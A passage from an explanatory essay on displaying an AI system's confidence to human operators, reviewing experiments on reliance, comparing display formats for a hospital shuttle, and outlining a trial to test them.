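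However, trust that follows accuracy isn't a failure, because people had no obvious reason to trust the classifier more if the display didn't make it more accurate. Whether they caught more of its mistakes matters more.

Warmsley and colleagues measured how appropriately people relied on a classifier that showed its confidence. Sixteen engineers and scientists from the researchers' own laboratory, in two rounds of eight, worked with two versions of the classifier, which labelled pictures of ships, cats and other simple subjects. Both versions were right 80% of the time. One used its softmax probability as confidence, while the other used a second network trained to predict whether the label was correct. For each picture, the software displayed either "I Need Assistance" or "I Do Not Need Assistance", and the participant had five seconds to decide whether to step in.

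The table gives the first-round results for a session of 50 pictures. The two percentages are calculated from the reported averages, on the basis that the classifier was right on 40 pictures and wrong on 10.

| Source of confidence | Correct labels people left alone | Wrong labels people stepped in on | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 77% | 53% | 90% |
| Learned self-assessment | 90% | 76% | 95% |

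Both rates improved, so participants got better at telling when the classifier needed their help. Their trust also rose by about 34%, and by about 52% in the second round. In that round, a trained model decided when to request help, using the classifier's confidence and a prediction of the person's trust.

The experiment shows that better confidence estimates led to better reliance, but it doesn't show that people can use a confidence number. Participants saw the number only after making their decision, and until then they had only the request for help. There was also no comparison group without requests. The participants all had experience with AI, the score on their screen penalised them for both kinds of mistake, and the researchers have applied for a patent on the method. A hospital should want other researchers to repeat the result before it buys such a system.

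### Income guesses and logic puzzles

Larger experiments outside physical systems have compared several displays directly. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 people to judge from a table of personal details whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. Most had help from a model that was right 80% of the time.

| What people saw | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
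| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer and its overall accuracy of 80% | 79.6% |
| The answer and its confidence in that answer | 82.5% |
| The answer, its overall accuracy and its accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Telling people the model's overall accuracy barely helped. Showing them either its confidence scores or its record on similar people produced a significant gain over working without AI, though only about one or two answers in 40. Both groups also did slightly better than the model alone.

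The AI was wrong in eight of the 40 cases. The researchers had chosen these eight so that its confidence was low in four and high in the other four. Compared with people who saw only the AI's answer, those who saw either kind of extra information were less likely to follow its wrong answers when its confidence was low and more likely to follow them when it was high.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026), a later article for doctors by some of the same researchers, appears to describe the same experiment. It says that the record on similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original analysis doesn't support that. People who saw this record followed confident errors slightly less often than people who saw confidence scores, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Both groups followed these errors more often than people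 who saw neither did.

In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested displays on two kinds of difficult problem. A hundred students completed patterns of shapes, and 80 others answered logic questions from the US law-school admission test. The AI was right on six of the ten problems in each set.

| Display | Shapes: correct | Logic: correct | Logic: followed right answers | Logic: recovered from wrong ones |
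|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer alone | 53.5% | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| With probabilities for each option | 60.5% | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| With an explanation by a language model | 57.0% | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| With an explanation by a human expert | Not tested | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| With a heatmap of important areas | 55.0% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The first version of the paper claimed that displaying probabilities led to significantly higher accuracy on the shape puzzles than displaying explanations, but a later revision withdrew this claim. Probabilities still scored highest among the displays, but no display gave a significant gain over the AI's answer alone. On the logic questions, probabilities didn't help. The language model had often assigned a very high probability to a wrong answer, so even careful readers would have had trouble using the probabilities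 to spot its errors.

Written explanations helped a lot with logic, perhaps because readers can check a written argument against a written question. They may not help someone watching a moving shuttle. The students' trust again didn't reliably reflect how well they did. In the logic test, they trusted probabilities slightly more than expert explanations (an average of 4.0 against 3.8 out of 5), although they answered fewer questions correctly with probabilities.

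For the shape puzzles, Cohen and colleagues also calculated the score if software, rather than the students, had used the probabilities to choose between answers. Their rule accepted the AI's answer when its top two probabilities were far apart and otherwise kept the student's answer. It would have scored 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for students who saw the same probabilities. The calculation reused those students' answers, so the rule hasn't been tested independently. Still, the result gives some support to engineers who would let confidence trigger an automatic response and involve the operator only in doubtful cases.

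### Why a good number may not help

Reading confidence displays takes time, and Warmsley and colleagues cite earlier findings that continually monitoring such information can increase workload. If an operator supervises six shuttles and spends half a second on each confidence reading every ten seconds, the readings take up 30% of her time. She will probably spend less time watching the video, where she might have seen a pedestrian herself.

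False alarms make the time an operator spends checking flags less valuable. When only one flag in 56 is real, she has good reason to check the next one less carefully. The drivers who got poorly matched notifications may have reasoned the same way.

She may also misread the number. Confidences of 0.95 and 0.999 both look high, but the first means the shuttle is wrong 1 time in 20 and the second 1 time in 1,000, a fiftyfold difference in risk. Behzad and colleagues point out that people often make mistakes with probabilities, such as neglecting how rare an event is. Displaying the chance of error instead, as "wrong 1 time in 20", might help, though none of these experiments tested that.

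Trust can also lag behind a system whose reliability changes quickly. Okamura and Yamada, in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, say that overtrust and undertrust are common when conditions change, and that few researchers have studied how to detect them. If the shuttle enters fog after a month of clear weather, its confidence may fall within a second, while the operator still expects it to perform as it did that month. The lag may be longer if people lose and regain trust at different speeds, as some participants in trust experiments do.

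Confident errors are the most serious of these problems, because a display can make them harder to catch. Suppose the operator catches 30% of the shuttle's errors without a display. With one, she catches 60% of those that come with low confidence, because she is alert, and 10% of those that come with high confidence. If x is the share of errors with low confidence, the share she catches is

0.6x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.1 + 0.5x

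The display raises the operator's catch rate above 30% only if more than 40% of errors come with low confidence. On a dry day, when perhaps 70% do, it raises her catch rate to 45%. In the first snow, if that share drops to 20%, the display lowers her catch rate to 20%. The same display can therefore help or hurt the same operator, depending on whether the confidence is still calibrated, and an experiment in one set of conditions wouldn't reveal this.

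### Numbers, colours, icons, records and alerts

The engineers could display the shuttle's confidence in several ways.

| Format | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | "Path clear: 0.97" | Keeps all the detail | Slow to read and easy to misread |
| Category | Green, amber or red | Quick to read | One colour can cover very different risks |
| Icon | A symbol for a dirty lens | Can show the cause | Covers only causes the designers expected |
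| Local track record | "Correct on 51 of 60 wet evenings" | Reveals a lack of experience | Adapts slowly to change |
| Alert on change | A tone when confidence drops below 0.90 | Leaves attention free | The operator may take silence as a sign of safety |

No experiment described here compares all five. Behzad and colleagues found no significant difference between a number and a local track record. They also suggest that displays without probabilities can calibrate trust better, citing McGuirl and Sarter's experiment and a driving study by Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013).

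A local track record can show operators that conditions are new, an advantage that an experiment with familiar cases can't demonstrate. The first time it snows, the record is empty and the screen can display "no earlier trips in snow", while a softmax score would still be a number such as 0.91. Engineers have to decide which trips count as similar, but the grouping needn't be perfect. The simple decision tree that Behzad and colleagues used was only 66% accurate at predicting whether the main model was right, but people who saw its groups still did better than people without AI.

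Alerts suit an operator with several vehicles, since she needs to check them only when something changes. Okamura and Yamada propose software that detects poor calibration from a person's behaviour. It could prompt the operator only when she keeps watching a shuttle that is doing well or ignores one that isn't. Warmsley and colleagues describe a similar method by Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), which predicts whether a person will rely on the machine with and without a cue, and shows the cue when it would move her towards the right choice. This reduced the number of cues while still avoiding over- and under-reliance. But the software has to estimate when the machine is likely to succeed, so a confident error would make its cues unreliable as well.

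For the shuttle, a sensible design would alert the operator when confidence drops and show the cause and the local record beside the alert, for her to read if she has time. The confidence value could stay on a second screen for engineers. This is a judgement based on how the operator works, and a trial could well show that it is wrong.

### From seconds to minutes

Most of these results apply poorly to emergencies. Participants in the image experiment had five seconds to decide, and the shuttle travels 40 metres in that time. Those in the income study typically took about 15 minutes to complete 50 practice and scored cases, or no more than 18 seconds each. When a pedestrian steps out 18 metres ahead of the shuttle, the operator has about two seconds to react, so no display is likely to help much.

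The results are more relevant to decisions that take minutes, such as whether to limit speed because of fog or cancel the evening service. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots had a similar task, since they could act, look at the result and reconsider. Updated confidence seems most likely to help operators who can do this.

Even then, a control room differs from the experiments in two ways. Participants in the income and image studies learned after every case whether the machine had been right, but an operator who stops the shuttle may never find out whether it would have stopped by itself. Failures also made up one case in five in both studies, while the shuttle operator sees only two or three a shift, so she gets little practice at recognising which confidence readings to doubt.

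### A trial that would settle the question

*Can you rely on me?* (Peintner, Manger and Riener, 2022) examined the central problem on a small scale, using a driving simulator and 49 drivers. When the car's prediction of what a pedestrian would do was uncertain, the simulator showed drivers the car's intended decision and its confidence, and they could help the car. Researchers could also test trained remote operators in a simulated control room, with six shuttles each and the usual distractions.

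The trial would randomly assign operators to five groups. One would see a confidence number, one a local track record, and one an alert when confidence changed. The other two would see no confidence information, but in one of them the shuttles would slow down automatically whenever confidence fell. Half the failures should come with low confidence and half with misleadingly high confidence, as might happen in the first snow. The researchers would measure how often operators stepped in when necessary, how often they did so needlessly, and how much stopping distance was left.

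The groups would have to be larger than those in past simulator studies. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 75% in the share of failures that operators catch, each group needs about 150 independent failures. Responses from the same operator tend to be similar, so with ten failures per operator and a modest correlation of 0.1, each group needs about 285 failures, or 29 operators. Comparing the groups on each of the two kinds of failure separately would take about 42 operators per group.

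At a realistic rate of 1 failure in 1,000 stretches, ten failures would take more than four shifts. The researchers could raise the rate to 1 in 200, so that ten failures fit into one shift, and run a smaller group at the realistic rate to check that operators behave the same way.

The case for displays would be strong if operators caught more failures of both kinds without making many more needless stops. If a display helped only with low-confidence failures, the hospital would have to switch it off or change it whenever conditions became unfamiliar. If shuttles that slowed down automatically did at least as well as those with any display, the hospital could rely on automatic slowing and save the operator's attention for things the sensors can't detect, such as the fire drill scheduled for four o'clock.
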